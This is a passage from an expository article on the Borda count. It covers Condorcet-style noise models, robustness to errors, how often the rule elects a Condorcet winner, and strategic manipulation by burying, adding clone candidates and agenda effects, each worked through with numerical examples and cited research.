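Let φ = (1−p)/p, the odds of a wrong answer against a right one. The probability that a voter casts a particular ballot is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs on which the ballot disagrees with the true ranking. The probability of the whole profile is the product of these probabilities over all voters, so it is proportional to φ^D, where D is the total number of disagreements.

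The most likely true ranking is therefore the one with the smallest D, which is the one Kemeny's rule chooses. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits Condorcet with this method. Condorcet also believed that a candidate who beats every rival is the most likely to be the best. Young shows that this is not always true, because the probability that A is best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings with A on top.

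Take the earlier election with three A-B-C ballots and two B-C-A ballots. A beats both rivals by 3 to 2, but B wins the Borda count by 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. If all six true rankings were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities are now proportional to these numbers:

| True ranking | Disagreements with the five ballots | Relative probability |
|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 4 | φ⁴ |
| A-C-B | 9 | φ⁹ |
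| B-A-C | 5 | φ⁵ |
| B-C-A | 6 | φ⁶ |
| C-A-B | 10 | φ¹⁰ |
| C-B-A | 11 | φ¹¹ |

A-B-C is always the most likely ranking. But the other ranking with A on top is very unlikely, while both rankings with B on top are plausible. The probability that each candidate is the best depends on p:

| p | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 40% | 44% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 62% | 37% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 89% | 11% | 0% |

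B is the most likely to be best when p is below about 0.594, and A is when p is above it.

### Why poor judgement favours the Borda winner

Young showed that as p approaches ½, the candidate most likely to be the best is the Borda winner. To see why, write φ = 1 − ε, where ε is very small. Then φ^D is approximately 1 − εD. Each candidate is on top in (m−1)! rankings, and the total probability of those rankings is larger when their average number of disagreements is smaller, so we only need to compare this average across candidates.

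All of these rankings put x above every rival, so each disagrees with every vote for a rival over x. There are n(m−1) votes in x's pairwise contests, and x receives its Borda score of them, so the number of these disagreements is

n(m−1) − Borda score of x.

For a pair that does not include x, half of the rankings have one order and half have the other, so each voter disagrees with half of them. These pairs therefore add the same amount to the average whichever candidate x is, and the candidate with the highest Borda score has the lowest average. In the example, the averages are 6.5 for A, 5.5 for B and 10.5 for C. Adding each candidate's Borda score (6, 7 and 2 respectively) gives 12.5 each time.

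When each comparison is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, A's 3–2 win over B is very weak evidence that A is better. B's 5–0 win over C is stronger evidence that B belongs near the top.

Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, say that Young's calculation seems to have used a different model from the one he intended, one in which both the voters' judgements and the truth may contain cycles. They confirm that the Borda result holds in both models. If several candidates tie for the highest Borda score, the smaller terms ignored above determine which of them is most likely to be best.

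### Better judges and larger electorates

As p approaches 1, φ approaches 0 and the term with the smallest exponent outweighs all the others. The candidate most likely to be best is then at the top of a Kemeny ranking, and so is the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the model with cycles, Elkind and Shah find that the candidate most likely to be best is the one chosen by Nicolaus Tideman's rule, which adds up the margins of each candidate's defeats and elects the candidate with the smallest total. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so it wins under this rule too.

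The more voters there are, the closer p must be to ½ for Young's result to apply. Elkind and Shah point out that if we copy every ballot k times, the value of φ at which two candidates are equally likely to be best becomes its kth root. In the example, the corresponding value of p falls from 0.594 with 5 voters to 0.510 with 50 and 0.501 with 500. For a large electorate, then, the theorem supports choosing the Borda winner over a Condorcet winner only if individual voters do hardly better than chance.

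When voters are more accurate, the two rules seldom disagree. If 500 people each had p = 0.7, they would almost never produce a profile with the proportions in the example. Most reasonable rules elect the best candidate given enough voters, although some need more than others. In a large electorate, the main remaining risk is mistaking the second-best candidate for the best. Under a normal approximation with three candidates and p = 0.6, the Borda count needs about 13% more voters, and plurality about 28% more, to be as reliable as a direct vote between those two.

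### When voters make the same mistakes

All of this assumes that voters err independently. Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, call that unrealistic when voters influence one another. If the two B-C-A voters in the example had copied the same newspaper, their ballots would contain only one independent opinion, so we should count three A-B-C ballots and one B-C-A ballot. A would then get 6 Borda points and B 5, and A would be the most likely to be best for every p above ½. The Borda count cannot make this correction, because copied ballots look the same as independent ones.

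A single voter's mistakes can also be related. Someone who overrates a party will probably overrate all of its candidates, so the comparisons those candidates win on that ballot are not independent evidence. The Borda count adds them up as if they were independent.

### How many votes does it take to recover a ranking?

Sometimes we want the whole true ranking, for example when we pay people to sort items by quality. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) analyzes how many ballots from Condorcet's model each rule needs to recover that ranking with a given probability, say 95%. Kemeny's rule needs the fewest. For Kemeny's rule, Copeland's rule and several other Condorcet methods, the number of ballots grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, and no rule can achieve slower growth.

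For the Borda count, a number of ballots proportional to m² log m is provably enough, where m is the number of candidates, and the rule may need fewer. Plurality needs a number that grows exponentially with m, because weak candidates almost never get a first place. With 20 candidates and p = 0.6, only about one ballot in 4,400 ranks the second-worst candidate first, so under plurality we would need many thousands of ballots to tell whether that candidate is better than the worst one.

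The theorem for the Borda count also covers other scoring rules in which each place earns more points than the next. The bound is lowest when the difference in points between adjacent places is constant, as in the Borda count. Otherwise, it is multiplied by the square of the ratio between the largest difference and the smallest. For Nauru's points of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, this ratio is 45 with ten candidates, so the bound is 2,025 times as large.

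Plurality's poor result applies only to recovering full rankings. Caragiannis and colleagues cite work by Chierichetti and Kleinberg that suggests plurality is not far from the best possible rule for finding one correct alternative.

### How often does the Borda count elect a Condorcet winner?

In many elections no candidate is objectively the best, because voters want different things. Researchers then choose a model of how preferences arise and calculate how often each rule's winner meets some standard. One standard, whatever one thinks of its merits, is electing the Condorcet winner when there is one. These are the probabilities for three candidates and a very large electorate:

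| How preferences arise | Plurality | Borda | Instant-runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each voter is equally likely to have any ranking | 76% | 90% | 96% |
| Every distribution of rankings is equally likely | 88% | 91% | 97% |
| Voters are spread evenly along a line and prefer nearer candidates, who stand at random points on it | 61% | 83% | 81% |

The first two rows come from a line of research that William Gehrlein and Peter Fishburn began in the 1970s. The third row can be calculated directly from the candidates' positions. The Borda count varies less across the three models than the other two rules do, but instant-runoff voting does better in the first two.

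With three candidates in the third model, the Borda count fails only by electing the middle candidate when the Condorcet winner is on one side. Suppose 200 voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with A at 0.45, B at 0.6 and C at 0.9. A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 105 to 95 and C by 135 to 65, but B wins the Borda count by 245 points to A's 240 because most of A's supporters rank B above C. Plurality and instant-runoff voting make the opposite mistake, failing only when the middle candidate is the Condorcet winner but has too few first places to win.

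Van Newenhizen (1992), in *The Borda Method Is Most Likely to Respect the Condorcet Principle*, proves that no scoring rule is more likely than the Borda count to rank a Condorcet winner first when profiles are uniformly distributed. The Borda count is also the scoring rule most likely to agree with the majority about any two given candidates.

We can derive this last point for three candidates if each voter is equally likely to have any ranking. Let the places earn 1, s and 0 points. A voter who prefers A to B adds one vote to A's majority and adds 1 − s, 1 or s points to A's lead, with equal probability. The average is ⅔ whatever s is, but the mean square is

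(1 + s² + (1 − s)²)/3,

which is smallest at s = ½. The correlation r between the majority margin and the lead in points is ⅔ divided by the square root of this mean square, so it is highest for the Borda count. In a large electorate, the two favour the same candidate with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. This is 89% for the Borda count and 80% for plurality. With ten candidates, the same method gives 83% and 65%.

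### How close does it come to the highest utility?

Another standard is the total utility that voters get from the winner. We saw earlier that the Borda count does best on this standard when utilities are uniformly distributed. Robert Weber also worked out how well it does. On his scale, a rule gets 0% if it does no better than choosing a candidate at random and 100% if it always chooses the one with the highest total utility. For a large electorate with independent uniform utilities, the results are:

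| Candidates | Plurality: √(3m)/(m+1) | Borda: √(m/(m+1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 87% |
| 5 | 65% | 91% |
| 10 | 50% | 95% |

The Borda count does better by this standard when there are more candidates, although it then agrees with majorities less often. We learn more about a voter's utility from a candidate's place among ten than from a place among three. Plurality uses only the first place, so it leaves out more of what voters know as the number of candidates grows.

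These figures assume a uniform distribution and no groups of voters who share tastes. Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, therefore tested seven rules on both standards, in random societies and in spatial models, where voters prefer candidates with positions close to their own.

### How much can one voter change?

The stability of a result depends partly on how far one ballot can move the totals. If x is first on a ballot and y is last, the ballot adds m−1 points to x's lead. If the positions are reversed, it takes m−1 points away. So when one voter changes a ballot, the gap between two candidates changes by at most

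(m−1) − (−(m−1)) = **2(m−1)**.

With m candidates, changing one ballot can shift the gap between two candidates' scores by at most 2(m−1) points, so a lead of G points survives if fewer than G/(2(m−1)) voters change their ballots. Adding a ballot can shift the gap by at most m−1. Swapping two neighbouring candidates on one ballot shifts it by 2 if they are the two we are comparing, and by at most 1 otherwise.

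In a poll of 2,489 people before the 1992 presidential election, Clinton had 3,189 Borda points and Bush had 2,561. One person could change this gap of 628 points by at most 4, so Bush could have drawn level only if at least 157 people had changed their ballots. Under plurality, Clinton led by 302 votes and one person could change the gap by at most 2, so at least 151 people would have had to change their ballots, which made the two results about equally secure. With n voters, one person can change the gap by at most 2/n of its largest possible size under either rule.

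### Random swaps in the worst case

Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka (2007), in *On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments*, study smaller errors. They pick a voter at random and swap two neighbouring candidates, also chosen at random, on that voter's ballot. They define a rule's robustness as the probability that the winner stays the same, in the profile where that probability is lowest.

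By this measure, plurality is very robust and the Borda count is not:

| Rule | Probability that the winner survives one swap, in the worst profile | With ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | At least (m−2)/(m−1) | At least 89% |
| Borda | At most 1/m, if m divides the number of voters | At most 10% |
| Copeland | At most 1/(m−1), if the number of voters is even | At most 11% |

The proof for plurality is short. A ballot has m−1 pairs of neighbouring candidates, and only swapping the top two can affect a plurality count.

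Suppose three ballots rank the candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, so that each candidate has 3 points, and A wins the tie-break. Each of the six possible swaps of adjacent candidates raises one candidate to 4 points. A remains the winner only when A gains the point, which happens in two of the six swaps. The same construction works for any number of candidates m, and the winner stays the same in 1/m of the swaps.

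The Borda count can be both more accurate than plurality and more sensitive to mistakes because it uses the whole ranking. Plurality counts only first choices, so it makes no difference whether a voter ranks the fifth and sixth candidates correctly. The Borda count includes that part of the ballot, with both its mistakes and its correct judgements. A single mistake can therefore decide the election when the totals are tied, but not when correct judgements have given one candidate a large enough lead. Stability alone doesn't make a rule accurate, since a rule that always elected the same candidate would be perfectly stable but would ignore the ballots.

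### Random changes in a typical election

Average results are much better for the Borda count. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, starts with random ballots, on which every ranking is equally likely, and gives each ballot a small chance of being "corrupted", which means that a new random ranking replaces it. With three candidates, he estimates these probabilities that the winner changes:

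| Rule | 1% chance of corruption | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6.6% | 14.9% | 20.9% |
| Borda | 6.6% | 15.0% | 21.4% |
| Kemeny | 7.1% | 15.4% | 21.5% |
| Instant-runoff | 7.8% | 16.2% | 22.5% |
| Copeland | 11.7% | 18.8% | 24.3% |

Plurality and the Borda count are almost equally stable in this model because when a scoring rule creates larger differences between candidates' scores, corrupted ballots also disturb the scores more, in the same proportion. As the number of voters grows, all scoring rules therefore become equally stable.

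Heilman conjectures that, for large electorates with random ballots, the Borda count is the most stable of the rules that never elect a Condorcet loser, give every candidate an equal chance of winning, and give each voter only a small influence. He shows that this would follow from an older conjecture that plurality is the most stable rule when voters name only one candidate. The Borda conjecture has so far been proved only for three candidates and very heavy corruption, where the corrupted ballots have almost no connection with the original ones.

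If the errors are swaps of neighbouring candidates, the Borda count is more stable than plurality on average. Suppose 1,000 people cast random ballots for ten candidates. The typical gap between two candidates, measured by its standard deviation, is about 14 votes under plurality and 135 points under the Borda count. Swapping one random pair of neighbours on each of 90 ballots typically changes the gap by about 2 votes under plurality, or 15% of the typical gap, and by about 6 points under the Borda count, or 5%.

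In the experiments in *On the Robustness of Winners*, Borda winners usually withstood more random swaps than plurality winners, which fits this calculation. The results are also consistent with the worst-case theorem, because profiles as finely balanced as a perfect cycle are rare.

### Errors around each voter's own opinion

Errors can also occur when voters have different opinions and no true ranking exists. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, when they worked with a non-profit that distributes donated food. To automate the choice of who gets each donation, they asked donors, recipients, volunteers and employees to each compare about 100 pairs of possible recipients. Machine-learning models then predicted each person's ranking for a new donation, and a voting rule combined the predictions. The models got about 90% of comparisons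 right, so the researchers wanted a rule whose result would stay the same despite the remaining errors.

The theorem assumes that each predicted ranking varies around that person's true ranking as Condorcet's model describes. If two candidates' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the probability that errors reverse their order falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. The necessary gap does not depend on the number of voters.

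Kemeny's rule, Copeland's rule and many other Condorcet methods have no such guarantee, even when every majority is large. Suppose 55% of the voters have the true ranking X-Y-Z and 45% have Y-Z-X, and that a prediction puts neighbouring candidates in the right order 75% of the time. Candidates two places apart are then in the right order about 87% of the time. In the first group, X and Y are neighbours, so a quarter of the predictions wrongly put Y above X. In the second group, they are two places apart, so only 13% wrongly put X above Y. X's share of the vote against Y therefore falls from 55% to about 47%. In a large electorate, Y will almost certainly have a majority over X on the predicted ballots.

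Y's Borda score per 100 voters falls from 145 to about 128, X's falls from 110 to 106, and Z's rises from 45 to 66. The gaps shrink, but the order is still Y, X, Z.

Kahng and colleagues also simulated Borda elections with 100 voters and 40 candidates. When all the true rankings clustered around one common ranking, they found no reversals as long as the predictions put neighbours in the right order at least 77% of the time. With noisier predictions, reversals were common between candidates with nearly equal scores but quickly became rare as the gap in scores grew. The researchers chose the Borda count for the food-donation system.

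They caution that the two theorems are not directly comparable, because one concerns gaps in Borda scores and the other majorities. In the example with X and Y, the Borda count is stable partly because it puts Y first even without errors, although 55% of the voters truly prefer X. Someone who thinks X should win will not see that stability as an advantage of the Borda count.

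## How can voters and parties manipulate a Borda election?

Besides making honest mistakes, voters may submit false rankings on purpose to get a better winner. No sensible rule prevents this completely. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that every rule that picks a single winner from the voters' rankings has at least one of these features:

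- Only one or two candidates can ever win.
- One voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.
- In some profile, a voter can get a better winner by submitting a false ranking.

When ties are broken by a fixed rule, the Borda count has the third feature, but so do plurality, instant-runoff voting and every Condorcet method. Critics of the Borda count must therefore show that it is worse than the alternatives.

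A single voter can sometimes change the winner by casting an insincere ranking. Suppose one voter sincerely ranks the candidates A-B-C-D and two others cast C-B-D-A. C wins with 7 points, ahead of B with 6. If the first voter casts B-A-D-C instead, B wins with 7 points to C's 6. This voter helps B win by moving B above A, a tactic called *compromising*, and reduces C's total by moving C down, which is called *burying*. Borda reportedly answered such objections by saying that he meant his method only for honest people.

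### Burying a rival

One hundred travellers from the east coast of North America are choosing between Orlando (O), New York (N) and Iqaluit (I), a small city in the Canadian Arctic. Their sincere rankings are 48 O-N-I, 44 N-O-I, 4 I-N-O and 4 I-O-N. New York's supporters can bury Orlando by ranking it last (N-I-O), and Orlando's supporters can bury New York in the same way (O-I-N).

| Who buries the main rival | O | N | I |
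|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 144 | 140 | 16 |
| Five supporters of N | 139 | 140 | 21 |
| All 44 supporters of N | 100 | 140 | 60 |
| All supporters of N and of O | 100 | 92 | 108 |

Five dishonest ballots are enough to make New York win. If both camps bury each other's favourite, the group goes to Iqaluit, although 92 of the 100 travellers like it least.

The Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser, but this guarantee applies to the ballots people cast, which may not be sincere. On the false ballots, Iqaluit beats Orlando by 52 to 48 and New York by 56 to 44, so a Condorcet method would also elect Iqaluit. Burying starts to work more easily under Borda, however. On sincere ballots, Orlando beats New York by 52 to 48 and Iqaluit by 92 to 8. Under a Condorcet method, burying Orlando would have no effect unless at least 42 of New York's 44 supporters did it, because otherwise Orlando would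 still beat both rivals.

Orlando's supporters cannot always defend themselves. If all 44 New York supporters bury Orlando, it has 100 points. The three totals always add up to 300, so at least one of the other cities must have 100 or more, however Orlando's supporters rank them. Orlando's supporters can either let New York win or bury New York in return and risk electing Iqaluit. New York's supporters face the same choice if Orlando's supporters all bury New York first, so each camp gains by convincing the other that it will not back down.

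Burying becomes more powerful as the number of candidates grows. With ten candidates, 11 strategic voters who rank X first and Y last give X 99 more points than Y, which outweighs the 98-point advantage Y gets from 98 sincere voters who rank Y immediately above X. Some rank-dependent rules reduce the power of burying by dropping extreme scores.

### How often can voters succeed?

How voters can manipulate a Borda election depends partly on how many of them can act together. In *Susceptibility to Manipulation* (1990), Saari found that with three candidates, the Borda count is the scoring rule least open to manipulation by very small groups. This result does not extend to four candidates.

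We can see part of the reason by giving the three places 1, s and 0 points and supposing that A is barely ahead of B. There are three kinds of voters who prefer B to A:

- A B-A-C voter can bury A, which improves B's position by s.
- A C-B-A voter can compromise by moving B to first place, which improves B's position by 1−s.
- A B-C-A voter is already doing as much as possible.

The larger of s and 1−s is smallest at s = ½, the Borda value. A voter can therefore shift the gap by at most half the value of a first place under the Borda count, while a compromising voter can shift it by the full value under plurality.

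For a large group, the number of voters who can gain by misreporting their rankings also matters. In a contest between two strong candidates and a weak one, few voters rank the weak candidate first, so few can compromise, but many rank it last and can bury a rival beneath it. In the travel election, 44 people could help New York by burying Orlando. Under plurality, only the four I-N-O voters could help New York by changing their votes, and that would only tie it with Orlando at 48.

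Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, estimated how often some group of voters could elect a candidate they all prefer to the sincere winner, if everyone else voted sincerely. Some of the simulated elections used American surveys from 1968 to 2008, in which people rated politicians from 0 to 100. The table gives the percentage of these elections in which manipulation was possible. Minimax is a Condorcet method that elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest.

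| Rule | Candidates | Any tactic | Burying alone | Compromising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 3 | 55 | 30 | 20 |
| Borda | 6 | 92 | 54 | 65 |
| Plurality | 3 | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Plurality | 6 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Minimax | 3 | 28 | 21 | 1 |
| Minimax | 6 | 57 | 33 | 6 |
| Instant-runoff | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Instant-runoff | 6 | 22 | 0 | 14 |

The Borda count does much worse than the other three rules and about as badly as approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. In 99% of the survey-based elections in which voters could manipulate the Borda count, they could do so with a simple strategy in which everyone who preferred a particular challenger to the sincere winner ranked that challenger first and the sincere winner last.

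Many of the opportunities these figures measure would be hard to use, because the group may include nearly half the electorate and the calculation assumes that nobody on the other side responds. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, use the same kind of measure but suggest several alternatives, such as accounting for the group's size, the risk that a tactic backfires and how easily other voters can block it. They also think that successful burying is likely to reduce voters' total utility, whereas compromising under plurality may raise or lower it.

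Green-Armytage says that under the seven other rules in his study, a Condorcet winner can always win with some set of ballots that no group has a reason to change. Under the Borda count, such ballots may not exist if the Condorcet winner's majorities are too narrow.

### Why more candidates make it worse

Results for elections with three or four candidates can be a poor guide to elections with more. Assuming that every ranking is equally likely, Pritchard and Wilson (2009) found that scoring rules compare quite differently on resistance to manipulation when there are five or more candidates.

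*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) uses a model in which each voter casts one popular ranking with probability θ and otherwise casts a random one. Every rule in the study has a threshold for θ. In a large electorate, a group of voters can almost always manipulate the result when θ is below the threshold and almost never when it is above.

The Borda count's threshold is (m−2)/(m+1), and we can derive it by comparing the top two candidates in the popular ranking, A and B. A voter who casts that ranking adds 1 point to A's lead. The remaining voters, a share 1−θ of the electorate, divide equally between A and B. Those who prefer A rank it (m+1)/3 places above B on average, but those who prefer B can put B first and A last, for a lead of m−1. B therefore overtakes A if

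(m−1)(1−θ)/2 > θ + (1−θ)(m+1)/6.

This simplifies to

**θ < (m−2)/(m+1).**

For plurality, everyone who prefers B can vote for B, so the condition is (1−θ)/2 > θ + (1−θ)/m, which gives a threshold of (m−2)/(3m−2). Here are the thresholds for several rules, where a lower figure means a more resistant rule:

| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 25% | 50% | 73% |
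| Black | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Plurality | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Baldwin and Nanson | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| Instant-runoff | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose there are ten candidates and 60% of voters cast the popular ranking. About 80% of voters then prefer A to B, but the other 20% can make B win the Borda count by burying A. Black's rule protects A because A remains the Condorcet winner. Baldwin's and Nanson's rules recalculate the scores after each elimination, which removes much of the benefit of burying.

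The model is very simple, so Durand compared its predictions with film ratings by Netflix users and with ballots from American ranked-choice elections. Manipulation was possible much more often in the Netflix data, but the order of the rules by manipulability was similar in both datasets and mostly matched the thresholds. In the Netflix data, the Borda count was about as manipulable as Black's rule with three candidates and became more manipulable as the number of candidates grew, as the formula predicts.

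### What happens if everyone votes strategically?

In the travel election, people buried their favorite's main rival because they thought Iqaluit had no chance. In *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (1993), Roger Myerson and Robert Weber study elections in which voters act on beliefs about who is in contention and the result must be consistent with those beliefs.

Under the Borda count, the belief that a candidate has no chance can bring that candidate into contention, whereas under plurality it can confirm itself because people stop voting for the candidate. Suppose 50 voters sincerely cast A-B-C and 50 cast B-A-C. If everyone thinks that only A and B can win, each voter does best to bury the other front-runner by ranking that candidate last. The ballots become 50 A-C-B and 50 B-C-A, and all three candidates have 100 points. If voters respond to this threat by voting sincerely, C drops to zero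 and burying looks safe again. In Myerson and Weber's model, beliefs and results can match here only if C is level with A and B, even though every voter likes C least.

Burt Monroe extended their analysis in *Raising Turkeys* (2001), where a "turkey" is an unpopular candidate who becomes a contender in this way. Once the totals are level, a handful of sincere supporters can elect the turkey, as Iqaluit's eight did.

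In these models, almost everyone votes strategically and the camps cannot make a deal. If only a minority vote strategically, a turkey is less likely to win. It is more likely that the side with more strategic voters defeats the side with more honest ones.

### Does it help that manipulation is hard to calculate?

A single manipulator who knows everyone else's ballots can easily work out which false ballot to cast, though some computer scientists have hoped that voters would be unable to do this. The manipulator puts their favourite first, then ranks the rivals from fewest points to most on the other ballots. If this ballot does not elect the favourite, no other ballot will.

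Two manipulators have a harder problem than one, because they have to coordinate their ballots. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011) proved in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* that this problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every large case efficiently unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Nadja Betzler, Rolf Niedermeier and Gerhard Woeginger independently proved the same result.

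The proof by Davies and colleagues translates a number puzzle into an election. The puzzle is to take a list of n whole numbers that add up to n(n+1) and find two orderings of the numbers 1 to n that add up, place by place, to the list. For the list 3, 4, 5, one solution is 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3. In the election, each number in the list is the most points that a particular rival can receive from the two manipulators without overtaking their favourite. Each of these rivals must receive exactly that many points, so finding the two ballots means solving the puzzle.

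A greedy method can miss the best plan. In a small example, two honest voters cast C-A-B-D and B-C-A-D, a group wants to elect D, and ties go to D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ballots only | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Greedy method: add D-A-B-C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Add a second D-A-B-C | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Add D-C-B-A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Better plan: add only D-B-A-C and D-A-C-B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

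The greedy method can need three manipulators when two would be enough if they coordinated. Earlier researchers proved that it never needs more than one manipulator above the minimum, so a group with one member to spare can manipulate the election without solving the hard problem.

NP-hardness also describes only the worst cases. Davies and colleagues designed a better method, which gives priority to the rivals who can absorb the most points per remaining ballot. In tests on random elections with 4 to 128 candidates, it found the smallest possible group of manipulators in 99% of the 32,502 elections for which they could determine the minimum size, while the greedy method did so in 75%. Many real elections also have too few candidates for the large, finely balanced cases behind the proof to arise.

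Manipulators may have more trouble finding out how other people will vote, since all these methods require knowing the other candidates' totals. But in a close race like the one between Orlando and New York, a rough opinion poll would be enough for them to work out which candidate to bury.

### Winning by adding candidates

A party can manipulate a Borda election even if every voter is sincere. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins 3 to 2. B's party now nominates a second candidate, B′, whom everyone ranks just below B:

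| Voters | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A-B-B′ | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | B-B′-A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now wins by 7 points to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. B and B′ are *clones*, which are candidates that every voter ranks next to one another. Maskin's MIIA condition allows this reversal because two voters rank B′ between B and A.

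For the general case, let p be the share of voters who prefer A, and let B's party run c candidates, including B. Everyone ranks these clones in the same order, with B at the top. Each of A's supporters adds only 1 point to A's lead over B, however many clones there are, because B is immediately below A. Each of B's supporters adds c points to B's lead over A. B therefore wins if c(1−p) > p, or

**p < c/(c+1).**

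This matches the (m−1)/m threshold in Borda's memoir, since m = c+1 here. B's party needs two candidates if A has 60% support, four if A has 75%, and ten if A has 90%.

Under plurality, clones hurt their own side by dividing its votes. If B's supporters spread their first places evenly over c clones, A needs only more than 1/(c+1) of the votes. Green-Armytage compares the rules in this way. The table shows the share of voters that A has to exceed:

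| Clones on B's side | Plurality | Instant-runoff or minimax | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 1/2 | 9/10 |

Plurality therefore encourages similar candidates to withdraw, while the Borda count encourages parties to run more of them, as politicians in Kiribati and Nauru have done.

The tactic works best when both sides agree which clone is best. If A's three supporters rank B′ above B while B's supporters rank B above B′, A wins with 6 points to B′'s 5 and B's 4. A party can make agreement likely by choosing an obviously weaker running mate, but A's supporters can still deliberately rank the weaker clone higher.

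A's party can respond with clones of its own. If it runs *a* candidates in total, each of A's supporters adds *a* points to A's lead over B, so A wins when *ap* > *c*(1−*p*). If both parties run the same number of candidates, the majority decides again. But either party can then gain by adding more, so the ballot keeps growing. In the Crooked Timber blog post *The Borda voting system is fatally defective*, John Q (2004) argues that the rule would be completely unworkable if anyone could stand. The objection is much weaker when an outside body fixes the list of candidates, or when nomination rules limit each party to one.

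Extra candidates can change the winner even if they are not clones. Imagine 11 voters at the points 0, 1, ..., 10 on a line, each preferring nearer candidates. A stands at 5¼ and B at 6¼, and A wins by 6 votes to 5. Then C enters at 8¼ and D at 10¼. The scores are now A 21, B 22, C 17 and D 6, so B wins. A is still the Condorcet winner, but the voter at 7 now ranks C between B and A, and the voter at 8 ranks D between them. Each of these rankings gives B one more point relative to A, which turns A's 1-point lead into a 1-point deficit.

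Green-Armytage also simulated elections in which voters and candidates had random positions on four issues. Each election started with two candidates, and he checked whether a third could enter, lose, and still change the winner to someone the entrant preferred. With nine potential entrants, at least one could do this in 7.6% of Borda elections, 0.9% of plurality elections and 0.2% of instant-runoff elections. He also tested withdrawals from elections with nine candidates. In 43% of plurality elections but only 2% of Borda elections, a losing candidate could get a better result by withdrawing. The 7.6% probably understates the danger from an organised party, because the potential entrants had random positions and only one could enter at a time.

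### When a loser withdraws

Removing candidates can be as disruptive as adding them. Seven voters cast these ballots:

| Voters | With D | Without D |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | C-B-A-D | C-B-A |
| 2 | B-A-D-C | B-A-C |
| 2 | A-D-C-B | A-C-B |

The Borda scores are A 13, B 12, C 11 and D 6. If D withdraws and officials recount the same ballots, the scores are A 6, B 7 and C 8. This reverses the order of the other three, even though D finished last and every voter preferred A to D.

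D beat C head to head in this example, by 4 to 3, so D could be considered a serious competitor. An example in Young's 1988 paper shows that weaker candidates can also change the order. It has 100 voters and six candidates, of whom a, b and c each beat d, e and f. When all six stand, the Borda order at the top is c, a, b, with 289, 285 and 283 points. If only those three stand, the order is b, a, c, with 117, 105 and 78.

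Whoever draws up the list of options may therefore be able to choose the result without changing any ballots. This is *agenda manipulation*, and it is easiest when people vote on proposals, because anyone can write a slightly worse version of a motion. In *The Borda Count and Agenda Manipulation* (1998), Dummett doubted that people would often add a clone deliberately. He defended the rule's general sensitivity to new candidates but accepted that the effect of clones was a defect.

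### The problem without any strategists

The philosopher William MacAskill uses the Borda count in a setting where nobody can vote dishonestly or nominate a clone. In *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem* (2016), he asks what people should do when they are unsure which moral theory is true. Some theories may only rank the available acts, with no measure of how much better one is than another. MacAskill treats the theories as voters, weights each one by the person's confidence in it, and has the person choose the act with the highest weighted Borda score. He prefers this to Condorcet methods because under them, becoming more confident in a theory can lead to an act that ranks lower in that theory, just as a voter can get a worse winner by taking part.

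The theories have no interests to pursue, but the person still has to list the options. Suppose she is 70% confident in a theory that ranks three acts A-B-C and 30% confident in one that ranks them B-C-A. C is a donation to a charity, which she could make by card or bank transfer. Both theories rank the two ways of paying as equally good.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The donation is one option | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 |
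| Each way of paying is an option | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3 |

She should do A if she lists the donation once and B if she lists it twice, although how she pays has no moral importance. The second theory ranks B above the donation and the donation above A, so listing the donation twice widens B's lead over A in that theory's scores.

Merging options that differ only trivially would solve this case, but there is no clear line between trivial and real differences, such as when she could also give different amounts or give to a slightly different charity. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord suggest giving every option a size and scoring an act by the total size of the options ranked below it, instead of their number. The two ways of paying would then share the size of the single donation, and A would win on either list. But the sizes now affect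 the result just as the number of options did. If she gives the donation twice the size of each other act, B wins again, so she needs a reason for the sizes that does not depend on how she happened to describe her choices.

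## How has the Borda count worked in real elections?

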